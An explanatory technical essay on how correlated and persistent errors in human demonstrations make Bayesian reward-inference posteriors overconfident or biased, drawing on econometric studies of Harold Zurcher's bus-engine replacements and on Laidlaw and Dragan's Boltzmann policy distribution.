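The posterior for θ has a standard deviation of 0.071, so its 95 percent interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the estimate. The estimate's real standard deviation is √5.9, or 2.43, times larger, so a correct interval would extend about 0.34 on either side. The observer's interval contains the true value only if the estimate falls within 1.96/2.43, or 0.81, of its real standard deviations from the truth, which happens 58 percent of the time for a normal distribution.

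The same number of actions and the same correlation can produce much better or worse results, depending on the size of the groups:

| 1,000 actions, correlation 0.1 within groups | Design effect | Effective sample size | How often the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 groups of 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 200 groups of 5 | 1.4 | 714 | 90% |
| 20 groups of 50 | 5.9 | 169 | 58% |
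| 5 groups of 200 | 20.9 | 48 | 33% |
| 1 group of 1,000 | 100.9 | 9.9 | 15% |

The posterior is equally wide in every row. The percentages for one and five groups are rough because they depend on the tendencies being nearly normally distributed. With many groups, the average is close to normal even if the tendencies are not.

To apply the formula, an observer has to know which actions belong together. In simulations by MacKinnon and colleagues, dividing the data into groups that were too small left out some of the dependence. Statistical tests then rejected true hypotheses far too often, and did so more often as the sample grew while the number of groups stayed fixed.

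### A limit on what one group can reveal

For a single group, the effective sample size is:

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

When ρ is positive, the effective number of independent actions never exceeds 1/ρ, however large m becomes. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10. Fifty actions count as 8.5 independent ones, and a thousand count as only 9.9. For the commuters who never change route, the correlation is 1, so each commuter's whole record counts as a single choice.

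The same limit applies to other sources of evidence that share their errors. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that several estimates of one quantity, when their errors are correlated, are equivalent to a smaller number of independent estimates, and that their combined precision can have an upper bound.

How an observer collects more data therefore matters a great deal. In the example of 20 commuters with 50 mornings each, watching the same people for another 50 mornings doubles the number of actions to 2,000 but raises the effective sample size only from 169 to 183. Since the posterior narrows as if the information had doubled, its 95 percent interval now contains the truth only 45 percent of the time. Recruiting 20 more commuters for 50 mornings each also gives 2,000 actions, but raises the effective sample size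 to 339. The interval still contains the truth only 58 percent of the time, so the new commuters make the estimate more accurate but leave the posterior just as overconfident.

The limit depends on every pair of actions in the group having the same correlation. If the correlation between errors fades as the actions get further apart, distant actions are nearly independent and a longer recording keeps adding information.

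### Errors and the features they affect

Correlated errors distort the posterior for a reward parameter only to the extent that the options in the related choices differ in that parameter's feature. For a choice between two actions, the score is alpha times the first action's feature value minus the second's, times the error. The error is 1 if the first action was chosen and 0 otherwise, minus the probability of choosing it. If the errors in a group are correlated but the feature differences vary in sign, some score covariances are positive and others negative.

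The Moulton factor, which MacKinnon and colleagues trace to a 1986 paper by Moulton, takes this into account:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) ρₓ ρₑ

Here ρₑ is the correlation between errors in a group, and ρₓ is the correlation between feature differences. ρₓ is 1 when every action in the group involves the same difference in the same feature. The formula comes from linear regression, but it also applies to choices between two actions if the choice probabilities are equally far from one half.

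Suppose that a driver who tends to turn left passes 50 junctions, that the errors have a correlation of 0.1, and that the toll road is always on the left. Every extra left turn then looks like a taste for toll roads, and the design effect is 5.9. If the toll road is instead on the left at 25 junctions and on the right at the other 25, the same tendency raises the estimated taste for tolls at half the junctions and lowers it at the rest. ρₓ is then −1/49 and the design effect is 0.9, so the posterior for the toll weight is slightly too wide.

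Hounyo (2026), in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?*, proved a general version for linear regression. Each observation has a weight that gives its influence on the quantity of interest, and each covariance between two errors counts in proportion to the product of their weights. In a simulation with 40 groups of 10 observations, the errors within a group had a correlation of 0.77. The real variance was 7.94 times the figure from the standard formula for a feature that was constant within each group, and 0.23 times that figure for a feature that varied only within groups. These ratios imply that a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true value about 51 percent of the time for the constant feature and nearly always for the varying one.

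A reward posterior can therefore be overconfident about one weight and too cautious about another after the same demonstrations. An observer who can choose the settings can partly control this. For the expert who habitually turns left, it would help to place the goal on the left in half of the mazes and on the right in the others. This protects only against habits the observer has thought of. Balancing left and right would not correct for a dislike of narrow corridors, for example.

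### When the posterior is too wide

Negative correlations between errors make the design effect smaller than 1. Suppose a commuter who takes route B on Monday always takes A on Tuesday, and the chance of B on either day is still 0.269. The correlation between the two choices is then −0.37, and the design effect is 0.63. With many such pairs, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the truth almost 99 percent of the time.

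In a large group, the average correlation ρ can't be far below zero. The variance of a sum is never negative, so for a group of size m, 1 + (m − 1)ρ can't be negative either. This means ρ must be at least −1/(m − 1), which is about −0.02 for a group of 50. *Properties and Deviations of Random Sums of Densely Dependent Random Variables* (2023) concludes that a system with a lot of dependence almost has to have an average correlation of zero or more.

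A correlation of about −0.02 between choices would remove all the variation from the total for a group of 50, as when a commuter takes route B on exactly 13 mornings in every 50. Someone would have to balance the whole record deliberately to produce this pattern, whereas any shared habit or mistaken belief produces positive correlations. Overconfidence is therefore more likely than underconfidence, at least for features that stay the same throughout a group.

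### Where the posterior settles

The design effect describes the posterior's width, but dependence can also determine where the posterior ends up. The commuters illustrate three outcomes, depending on who is in the data and whether their errors average out.

If the observer watches more and more commuters for 50 mornings each, and their tendencies average 0.731, the estimate approaches the true θ of 1, but the posterior remains too narrow by a constant factor of 2.43. The estimate approaches the true value only if the Boltzmann probabilities are right on average for the people who reach each state. This condition is hard to meet in a task with many steps. For instance, drivers who believe that the bridge is always jammed seldom reach the junctions beside it, so the drivers observed there are not typical of everyone with the same reward.

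Suppose instead that the observer keeps a longer record of one commuter, whose own tendency is 0.591, one standard deviation below the average. The estimate then approaches log(0.591/0.409), or 0.37. After 1,000 mornings the posterior's 95 percent interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.49, far from the true value of 1. For a commuter one standard deviation above the average, the estimate would approach 1.91. Each commuter's record gives a stable estimate, but that estimate depends on which commuter the observer happened to choose. Recording more mornings narrows the posterior around the estimate without removing this dependence.

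The theorem about posterior width does not cover the gap between this answer and the truth, because Koers and colleagues require the total score, divided by the square root of the number of observations, to stay bounded as the sample grows. With a single commuter, the total score at the true reward grows in proportion to the number of observations, so the condition fails. The theorem does apply if one treats that commuter's tendency as fixed, but then the best-fitting value is 0.37 and the interval is accurate only for that value.

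In the remaining case, all the commuters make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a false rumour about roadworks lowers their average probability of taking route A from 0.731 to 0.6. As the observer recruits more commuters, the estimate approaches log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The posterior converges on the wrong reward, and a larger or more varied group doesn't help if everyone in it has heard the rumour.

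Replacing the posterior's covariance with the sandwich covariance, as Müller (2013) proposed in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, would not fix this error either. The sandwich covariance describes how the estimate varies around the best-fitting parameter, here 0.41, but not how far that parameter is from 1. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, observes that theoretical work usually assumes the best-fitting parameter is the one of interest.

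Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, examined when that assumption is reasonable. They studied linear economic models and removed sampling error by supposing that the observer knows the data's distribution exactly. They then asked which prior beliefs about the model's errors would lead a Bayesian to settle on the best-fitting value. Within the class of priors they considered, the observer must believe that the errors are negligible, and must keep believing they are as small as possible even when the data plainly contradict the model. The result no longer holds if such a prior is changed slightly.

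Their own remedy is an interval centred on the best-fitting value that widens as the model fits worse. It contains the true value with the stated average probability under every prior in the class. But an observer needs more observable quantities than unknown parameters to measure the misfit. The two-route commute has one unknown, θ, and one observable quantity, the overall frequency of route A, and some value of θ always matches that frequency perfectly. The observer can estimate ρ by comparing how much commuters' tendencies vary, but this comparison cannot reveal a rumour that has shifted all of them by the same amount.

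## What if errors persist within one demonstration?

Errors that persist for several actions make the posterior too narrow. They can also move its centre, because an earlier error often affects which state the person reaches next.

### Dependence through the state and through hidden causes

An early action often affects later ones by changing the person's situation, as when a driver joins the motorway and then has to choose among its exits. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, calls this structural state dependence, a term he took from Heckman. It doesn't invalidate the product of likelihoods, because each factor is already conditional on the state.

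The harm comes from causes that outlast a single action and are missing from the observer's description of the state, such as tiredness or a misread map. Subgoals can have the same effect. Someone who has decided to buy petrol may make a dozen turns away from home, and an observer who doesn't know about the petrol has to explain each turn separately. Norets (2009), in *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables*, gives ability, health and personal taste as other hidden factors that probably persist.

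An observer can sometimes make a harmful dependence harmless by adding the past to the state, a standard technique described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (Khwaja and Srivastava, 2026). For example, if a commuter tends to repeat yesterday's route, the observer can include that route in today's state. This only works for things the observer has recorded, so it doesn't help with fatigue or misread maps.

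The observer also has to decide whether the repetition reflects a preference or an error. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) interprets autocorrelation in people's choices as a cost of switching. A real switching cost is part of the person's preferences and belongs in the reward. But if the commuter is not paying attention, the repetition is an error, and adding a switching cost to the reward treats it as a preference.

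### A commuter who repeats yesterday's route

Suppose that the commuter in the two-route example repeats the previous morning's route with probability 0.8, without thinking about it, and otherwise chooses afresh. The first choice and all the later fresh choices follow the Boltzmann model with alpha at 1. If R1 is true, the chance of route A on any one morning is therefore still 0.731. But after one A, the chance of another is much higher under both rewards:

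Under R1: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.946

Under R2: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.854

The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.1083, so a repeated A multiplies the odds for R1 by 1.1083 instead of 2.718. After ten A's, the odds are 2.718 × 1.1083⁹, or about 6.9 to 1. Two independent A's would give slightly more, 7.4 to 1. The product likelihood gives 22,000 to 1.

A change of route is stronger evidence than a repetition because it must have been a fresh choice. The chance of a B after an A is 0.2 × 0.269 under R1 and 0.2 × 0.731 under R2, so a switch to B divides the odds for R1 by the full 2.718. The order of the choices therefore matters. Seven A's followed by three B's favour R1 by only 1.5 to 1, but if the three B's fall on the second, fifth and eighth mornings, the odds are 3.7 to 1. The product likelihood gives 55 to 1 in both cases.

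In a long record, the correlation between two choices is 0.8 if they are one morning apart, 0.64 if they are two apart, and so on, falling by a fifth each time. Adding up the covariances gives the design effect:

1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 1 + 2 × 4 = 9

The estimate's real variance is therefore nine times the posterior variance, and its standard deviation is three times as large. A nominal 95 percent interval contains the true value 49 percent of the time. For any probability r of repeating the last choice, the real variance is (1 + r)/(1 − r) times the posterior variance.

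| Probability of repeating | Odds for R1 after ten A's | Real variance divided by posterior variance | Independent mornings per 1,000 recorded | How often the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22,000 to 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 840 to 1 | 1.5 | 667 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 44 to 1 | 3 | 333 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 6.9 to 1 | 9 | 111 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 3.4 to 1 | 39 | 26 | 25% |

The first column of results shows that even mild repetition greatly reduces the odds after a run of identical choices. A repetition probability of 0.2 lowers the odds after ten A's from 22,000 to 840, but barely reduces the interval's coverage.

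Repetition doesn't shift the centre of this commuter's posterior. The commuter starts every morning at home, whatever happened the day before, so the proportion of A's still approaches 0.731 and the estimate approaches the true value.

### Errors that affect which states a person reaches

In most tasks, each action affects the next state, so people with different errors reach different states. For example, drivers who think a bridge is jammed avoid the junctions beside it.

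In a simple example, drivers at a junction choose between a toll road and a free road. Those who take the toll road come to a second junction, where they can stay on it or leave. The two options at each junction are equally good for these drivers, so the options' true Q-values are equal and the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. But every driver is wrong about that day's traffic. Half think the toll road is clear and choose it with probability 0.8 at each junction, while the other half think it is jammed and choose it with probability 0.2.

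At the first junction the errors cancel out, and half of all drivers take the toll road. But four-fifths of those who take it think it is clear, so the chance of staying on it at the second junction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. An observer who looked only at the second junction would estimate the difference in Q-values at 0.75. Someone who fits a single value to both junctions finds that drivers chose the toll road 56 percent of the time, and estimates the difference at 0.24. The posterior narrows around that value as the number of drivers grows.

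The drivers' mistaken beliefs were evenly balanced at the start, so no shared bias caused this shift. The product likelihood assumes that drivers at the second junction make the same mix of errors as drivers at the first. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* describes the general mechanism: if hidden shocks are autocorrelated, a person's previous choice is correlated with the current shock because both depend on an earlier shock.

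The direction of the shift depends on the task. In this example, drivers who overrate the toll road are more likely to be seen choosing it again. If the second junction were on the free road instead, the same beliefs would make tolls look unattractive.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists have tested the independence assumption more thoroughly than anyone in inverse reinforcement learning. Their field, dynamic discrete choice, uses a nearly identical model, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). The paper treats whole trajectories as independent when constructing confidence intervals, but it still assumes that each action within a trajectory depends only on the current state.

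Rust introduced the standard test case in 1987. Harold Zurcher was the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and each month he decided which buses needed a new engine. Rust had ten years of Zurcher's records. Most studies in this area start with a cost function and work out the best replacement policy. Rust called his task the "inverse" problem because he started with Zurcher's decisions and worked back to the costs.

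The state in his model is x, the mileage since the last engine replacement. The reward each month is the negative of Zurcher's costs:

Keep the engine: −c(x) + ε(0)

Replace it: −RC + ε(1)

Here c(x) is the operating cost, which rises with mileage, and RC is the cost of a replacement. The two ε terms are the hidden shocks. A component may have failed, or a driver may have reported that the bus was running smoothly. On the replacement side, all the service bays may have been full. These are good reasons for a decision, but an observer who can't see them can't tell the decision from a mistake.

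Rust then made what he called the conditional independence assumption. For each month t, with iₜ as the decision:

P(xₜ₊₁, εₜ₊₁ | xₜ, εₜ, iₜ) = P(εₜ₊₁ | xₜ₊₁) × P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, iₜ)

The first factor means that this month's shocks can affect next month's only through the mileage. The second means that the mileage doesn't depend on the shocks. Together they lead to the usual product of action probabilities, as Shum shows in *Lecture notes* on the model. Rust admitted that the assumption was strong. Without it, he would have had to track every possible combination of hidden shocks while solving for Zurcher's best policy, which was impractical on the computers of the time.

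The independence assumption could fail over time, since an engine that runs badly in March probably still runs badly in April. A referee suggested that when the service bays are full, Zurcher may also delay work on several buses at once, which would make the shocks dependent across buses. Rust accepted the point but thought it less serious than the possible dependence over time.

To test for dependence over time, he added last month's decision to the formula for this month's. If the shocks are independent given the mileage, the coefficient on last month's decision should be zero. If they persist, that decision carries information about last month's hidden shock, and therefore about this month's.

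Rust applied the test to 104 buses in four groups. He rejected independence for the three groups of newer buses (p = 0.0043) but not for the fourth group, which had 37 older buses (p = 0.15). When he pooled all four groups, the evidence against independence was much stronger (p ≈ 0.000004). He suspected that lasting differences between buses were the cause, because an unusually troublesome bus has similar shocks every month. He advised dividing the buses into more uniform groups.

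The result for group 4 is weaker support for independence than it may seem. The group had only 33 engine replacements in 4,292 monthly observations, which gave little information about what happens after a replacement. The result also depended on the rest of the model. When Rust assumed that Zurcher ignored all future costs, he rejected independence for group 4 as well, with a p-value below 1 in 100 million. If the observer is wrong about how far ahead a person looks, the errors can appear to persist even if the real shocks don't.

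### Hidden costs that persist

Norets relaxed the assumption in 2009. In his version of the model, the hidden cost of keeping an engine carries over from month to month:

εₜ = ρ εₜ₋₁ + new noise

The number ρ is the correlation between one month's hidden cost and the next month's. When ρ is zero, the costs are independent, as Rust assumed. A new engine resets the hidden cost to zero.

The likelihood is hard to compute because the observer has to average over every path the hidden cost could have taken, which requires an integral with one dimension per month. For Rust's data, the integral can exceed 200 dimensions. Norets avoided computing it by using a Gibbs sampler, which draws each group of unknowns in turn while holding the others fixed.

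In each round, the sampler first draws every month's difference in value between keeping and replacing the engine, allowing only differences that agree with Zurcher's actual decision. It then draws each month's hidden cost, given these differences and the hidden costs in the months before and after. Finally, it draws new values for the cost parameters, the mileage probabilities and ρ. After many rounds, the draws represent the joint posterior over all the unknowns, so uncertainty about the hidden costs carries over into uncertainty about the reward.

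The choice of unknowns in the first step was important. If the sampler instead draws the hidden shocks and computes the values from them, every observed decision puts a complicated constraint on the parameters. Norets found that with more than 100 observations, this sampler never accepted a new draw. Sampling also requires solving Zurcher's planning problem for each new set of parameters. Norets saved time by starting from the approximate solution for an earlier, similar set.

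*Implementation of Bayesian Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Norets, 2009) simulated decisions with ρ at 0.85 and a replacement cost of 10, then fitted two models. The model with persistent hidden costs estimated ρ at 0.84 and gave the replacement cost a posterior mean of 10.73, with a standard deviation of 1.33. The model that assumed independence gave the replacement cost a posterior mean of 3.14, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Its posterior was about six times narrower, and the true value was 30 standard deviations from its mean. Both models used cost priors centred on the true values, so the prior cannot explain the error.

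Most of this gap is a matter of scale, as Norets noticed. The independent model fixes the size of the hidden shocks and measures all costs relative to them. If persistent shocks make the decisions look noisier, all the estimated costs shrink together, much as rewards would shrink to compensate for too high an alpha. The estimated cost of mileage was also too low, at 0.0009 against a true value of 0.003, so the ratio between the two costs was close to correct. The standard deviation was 7 percent of the estimate in the independent model and 12 percent in the other, so relative to the estimates, the independent model's posterior was narrower by a factor of 1.7 instead of six.

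A change of scale doesn't explain all of the difference, though. The independent model put the chance of a replacement too low for engines with low mileage and much too high for engines with high mileage. It also predicted that the chance rises steadily with mileage, whereas the model with persistent costs predicted that it first falls. When Norets fitted both models to data simulated with independent shocks, their predictions were very similar. The difference therefore came from the persistence rather than the shape of the noise, which also differed between the two models. Since he used one simulated data set for each comparison, the experiment shows how far off a posterior can be, but not how often its intervals miss the truth.

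Blevins (2011), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating Dynamic Microeconomic Models*, comes closer to measuring that. He simulated 25 data sets, each with 100 buses over 100 months. The hidden factor in his model is engine condition, which has a month-to-month correlation of 0.8 and affects both running costs and how far the bus travels. The model therefore violates both parts of Rust's assumption.

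Blevins estimated the costs with a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses about the hidden condition. Each month it moves the guesses forward, then gives more weight to those that fit the observed mileage and decision. The table shows the results next to those of Norets.

| Simulation | True replacement cost | Estimate assuming independence | Estimate allowing for persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
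| Norets, one data set (posterior standard deviation) | 10 | 3.14 (0.23) | 10.73 (1.33) |
| Blevins, 25 data sets (standard deviation across data sets) | 7 | 5.34 (0.17) | 6.89 (0.91) |

The estimates that ignored the hidden condition varied least from one data set to the next, but their average was almost ten standard deviations below the true value. This shift in the centre of the estimate is the second kind of harm. Scale alone can't explain it, because the estimated mileage cost fell from 1 to 0.57, a proportionally larger drop than in the replacement cost. The ratio of mileage cost to replacement cost was about 25 percent too low, so an observer would have been wrong about the trade-off between them.

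The better estimates were also less precise. The standard deviation for the replacement cost was 0.30 when Blevins gave the estimator the hidden condition, and 0.91 when the estimator had to infer it with the particle filter. Much of the independent model's apparent precision came from ignoring an unknown history.

### What Zurcher's records show

Both authors also analysed the real records for group 4. Norets ran his sampler six times, with a million draws each. The posterior mean of ρ was between −0.18 and 0.15, and the probability that ρ is positive was between 0.54 and 0.66. He concluded that there was no strong evidence against Rust's assumption.

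More than 4,000 monthly observations gave little evidence about whether the hidden costs persist. The standard deviation of ρ was between 0.29 and 0.49, compared with 0.57 for a flat distribution over the whole range that Norets allowed. A posterior that includes ρ accounts for this uncertainty. Norets's standard deviation for the replacement cost was between 2.4 and 3.2, while Rust's original analysis of the same group had a standard error of 1.6. Some of that range comes from noticeable differences between runs of the sampler, but all six runs gave a standard deviation larger than Rust's standard error.

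Blevins did find a persistent hidden factor in the same records, with a correlation of 0.986 from one month to the next and 0.84 over a year. Adding the factor improved the fit so much that he firmly rejected the model without it. But the factor affected only how far the buses travelled. Its estimated effect on costs was zero, with a standard error of 0.014, and including it raised the estimated replacement cost only from 8.53 to 8.76.

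These findings are compatible, because Norets looked for persistence only in the hidden costs and Blevins found it only in the mileage. Rust had already found in 1987 that a bus's mileage in one month helped to predict its mileage in the next, even after allowing for lasting differences between buses. The effect largely disappeared when he rounded mileage to intervals of 5,000 miles, as he did in the main model and as Norets did later. Some buses probably had lighter duties for long periods. Such a factor makes the states dependent in a way that the model omits, but it affects decisions only slightly, through Zurcher's expectations about future mileage.

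So assuming independent shocks probably did little damage to the estimated costs for group 4. We shouldn't expect the same of most demonstrations. Zurcher had more than 20 years of experience and made his decisions a month apart, so a passing mood or a piece of bad information had time to fade. A person steering a robot through a task acts again within seconds. Rust rejected independence for the newer buses even under Zurcher's more favourable conditions.

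### Choosing the wrong kind of persistence

An observer who allows for persistent errors must also specify how they persist. Norets and Blevins both used an autoregressive process, in which each period's hidden value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise. This process is convenient, but it may not match how people's errors persist. Tiredness may build up slowly and end suddenly with a cup of coffee, and a mistaken belief may last unchanged until something corrects it.

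In *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, Chen (2025) worked out how much such a choice can matter. He starts with a reference process, usually autoregressive, and considers other processes that differ from it by a limited amount. In models without a fixed end date, the alternatives must keep the same long-run distribution of the hidden variable, so only its movement over time changes. He then finds the highest and lowest values of the quantity of interest that any of these processes allows, while requiring the model to match the data.

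One application was the demand for new cars in Britain, Germany and France, where the hidden variable reflects product qualities that buyers can see and the economist can't. Chen found that the estimated response to prices was fairly robust, differing from the reference estimate by at most 6 percent in France and 15 percent in Germany. His estimate of how much buyers would gain from an extra $3,000 subsidy for electric cars could differ by about 25 percent in Britain and France, and by 103 percent in Germany. The lowest possible gain in Germany was still $309 million, so the subsidy would have benefited buyers under every process he considered.

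The second application was closer to a demonstration because it concerned New York taxi drivers deciding during a shift whether to keep working. The hidden variable was a market-wide shock. The estimated response of working hours to earnings could differ from the reference by up to 77 percent for weekday drivers and 43 percent for weekend drivers.

These figures are worst cases and don't measure how wrong the usual models are. They also start from a model that includes persistence, so they leave out the error from ignoring it, which Chen says is still the norm in applied work. But they suggest that the size of the error depends heavily on what an observer wants to know. The observer may predict a person's reaction to familiar changes quite well and still be far off about how much the person would gain from something new.

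## How much does another demonstration by the same person add?

Another demonstration by the same person may add nothing, because habits and mistaken beliefs often last longer than a recording session. In the extreme case, the commuter chose a route once, according to the Boltzmann probabilities, and has taken it ever since. Ten observations of route A then favor R1 by 2.7 to 1, the same as one observation, because given the first choice, the other nine were certain under both rewards.

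Under the product likelihood, the same ten A's give odds of 22,000 to 1. If half of all commuters have reward R1 and half have R2, then 26.9 percent of them have settled on the route that is worse for them. An observer who uses the product likelihood infers the wrong reward for these commuters, while giving every inference they make a probability of 99.995 percent.

The odds fall sharply even if the observer thinks a settled habit is unlikely. If there is a 1 percent chance that the commuter has a habit and otherwise chooses afresh every morning, ten A's have a probability of 0.0505 under R1 and 0.0027 under R2, which gives odds of 19 to 1. If the chance of a habit is 10 percent, the odds are 4.2 to 1. Someone choosing afresh under R2 would hardly ever produce ten A's, so a habit is the main explanation for them under that reward, even at 1 percent.

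Treating ten copies of one choice as independent gives the same odds, e¹⁰, as a single choice by someone with an alpha of 10. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines what happens when a robot overestimates alpha. As the assumed alpha rises, the robot becomes more confident, and if the person has made a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially. Treating repeated recordings of a bad habit as independent can have the same effect, even if the observer has the right alpha for each choice.

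### What repetition reveals

Repetition does show what the person is likely to do next when the options stay the same. After seeing a commuter take route A ten times, an observer can be fairly sure they will take it again, without knowing which reward explains the choice. But if a third route opens, predicting whether the commuter will switch requires knowing whether they take A because it is quick or out of habit after missing a turn years ago.

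A long enough record can reveal the person's whole policy, at least in the states the person visits. Even this would not fully determine the reward of a perfect Boltzmann demonstrator. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two kinds of change to the reward cannot be detected from such a policy. Potential shaping adds reward for entering certain states and subtracts it for leaving them, in amounts that cancel out after discounting. The other change moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If the demonstrator has settled habits, it is also unclear how good the policy is for that person.

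The observer can learn more from a new situation than from further repetition. Seeing the commuter choose A on the usual roads for years more would not shift the odds. If a road closure made the commuter reconsider, the new choice could shift them by another factor of 2.718, provided its error was independent of the old one.

### One person's reward or a shared one

The value of another demonstration also depends on whose reward the observer wants to learn. Suppose that ten commuters share one reward and each has independently settled on a route. If seven take A and three take B, the odds for R1 are e⁴, or 55 to 1. Recording the same commuters for more mornings leaves the odds at 55 to 1, but the product likelihood counts ten mornings as a hundred independent choices and gives e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷ to 1. Adding an eleventh commuter would shift the correct odds by a factor of e, about 2.718.

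If commuters want different things and the observer is interested in just one commuter, the other nine show only what commuters tend to want. A lasting personal taste, such as a love of scenery, is then part of the reward being estimated, and further demonstrations by the same driver help to measure it. If the observer were estimating a shared reward instead, that taste would be an error that recurs in every recording of the driver. A lasting mistake is an error whichever reward the observer is estimating.

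Choices pooled across people do not show how consistent each person is. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that a 60 percent share for option A could mean that everyone chooses A with probability 0.6, or that 60 percent of people always choose it. Asking the same people twice would distinguish these cases, because 36 percent would choose A both times in the first case and 60 percent would in the second.

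Fitting one reward to people with different tastes can also give wrong predictions. In a snack-food experiment that Si reanalysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 percent of the time. In a Boltzmann model with a single reward, the log odds of the first two comparisons add up to those of the third, so the third figure should be 88 percent instead of 61. Si shows that four groups of people, each with a fixed ranking, would reproduce all three figures exactly. For example, 58 percent of people could prefer KitKat to M&M's and M&M's to Fruit Snacks, while another 39 percent put Fruit Snacks first. In this experiment and a second one on judging images, differences between people explained the results better than differences in how hard the pairs were to compare.

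### A distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan built the idea of a lasting policy into their model of human behaviour. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, a person makes one noisy choice of a whole policy and then acts on it. For a policy π, let V(π; R) be the total discounted reward that someone who follows π can expect from the start. The probability of the policy is:

P(π | R) ∝ exp(α V(π; R)) × P₀(π)

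P₀ is the base measure, which gives the relative weight of each policy before the reward comes in. The exponential then favours policies that work well. As the person acts, the observer updates the distribution over policies with Bayes' theorem, and predicts the next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible:

P(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, R) = Σ π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(π | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, R), summing over policies π

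With a continuous range of policies, an integral replaces the sum. Earlier actions now affect the prediction even though the observer already knows the reward.

In Laidlaw and Dragan's example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, route A has a reward of 4, route B 5 and route C 1. For the fifth day, the Boltzmann model gives route B a probability of 72 percent, while the policy distribution gives route A 73 percent. Both figures follow from setting alpha to 1, counting one day's reward and giving every policy equal weight in the base measure. With the same settings, the policy distribution gives B only 46 percent on the first day, A 35 percent and C 19 percent. The same alpha therefore implies noisier behaviour under the policy distribution than under the Boltzmann model, so an observer can't carry a value over from one to the other without adjusting it.

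For the base measure, Laidlaw and Dragan used a separate Dirichlet distribution in each state. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, such as the chances of routes A, B and C. Its shape depends on a concentration parameter, written c here (alpha in their paper, where beta is the rationality parameter). When c is 1, every list is equally likely. When c is well below 1, most of the weight falls on policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. As c approaches zero in the two-route example, the model becomes the one where the commuter settles on one route for good.

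In the notes to their code, Laidlaw and Dragan describe the rationality parameter as controlling how suboptimal the person is, and the concentration as controlling how inconsistent the person is. In the ordinary Boltzmann model, alpha controls both, so someone who often picks the worse route must also often change route.

Choices in different states are related in this model because the return depends on all of them together. For instance, driving towards a bridge makes sense only if the driver then crosses it. But the base measure treats the states as independent, so the exact distribution cannot represent a general habit, such as turning left at junctions where both directions are equally good.

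### Computing the distribution

A policy gives action probabilities for every state, so the space of possible policies is far too large to search directly. Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution over policies with a neural network. The network takes the current state and a latent vector z, a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and returns action probabilities. Each value of z gives one complete policy, so drawing z at random gives a random policy. In their main experiments, z had 1,000 entries.

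They trained the network to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution over policies and the target. This amounts to maximizing the sum of the average αV(π; R) and the entropy of the distribution, which measures how varied the policies are. Reinforcement learning can raise the average by running sampled policies and adjusting the network to increase their rewards. The entropy is harder to raise because nobody can calculate it directly in a space this large.

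To estimate it, they trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the first network's policies from policies drawn at random from the base measure. The discriminator learns to give high scores to the former and low scores to the latter. When it is as good as possible, its average score on the first network's policies equals their divergence from the base measure, which is the negative of their entropy apart from a constant. The first network therefore learns to maximize:

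average of [α V(π; R) − d(π)]

Here d(π) is the discriminator's score. A policy does well if it earns a high return and is hard to distinguish from a random draw. The discriminator scored each policy from a sequence of ten states and actions. Longer sequences made the discriminator's task too easy and the training unstable.

Laidlaw and Dragan tried two ways of predicting a person's next action. One approximated the posterior over z with independent normal distributions, which was slow and couldn't represent several separate explanations of the same behaviour. The other sampled 50,000 policies, recorded a trajectory from each, and trained a transformer (a neural network for sequences) to predict the next action from everything that came before. Neither method requires prior recordings of people, but both require a known reward.

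### Walkers and cooks

In the first test, simulated walkers on a grid went back and forth around an obstacle to collect apples. Each walker had a usual direction for each leg of the trip and took it with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0.5 to 1 across walkers. Laidlaw and Dragan scored predictions by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that a model assigned to the actions the walkers took, so a lower score is better.

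The policy distribution predicted the most consistent walkers particularly well, but it also beat the Boltzmann model for walkers who picked a direction at random each time. It did so because the simulated walkers never turned back halfway. The policy distribution learned this pattern from their earlier steps, while the Boltzmann model kept assigning some probability to a reversal. So some of the advantage came from a regularity that Laidlaw and Dragan had built into all the walkers, regardless of how consistently they chose the same direction.

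The second test used recordings of real people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. The games lasted about three minutes each and covered three kitchen layouts, Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. In all three, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing, which would score 1.79 if it gave the game's six actions equal probability. The policy distribution with the transformer came close to behaviour cloning, in which a network was trained to copy human play from recordings of many other people's games. The version with independent normal distributions did worse than the transformer version.

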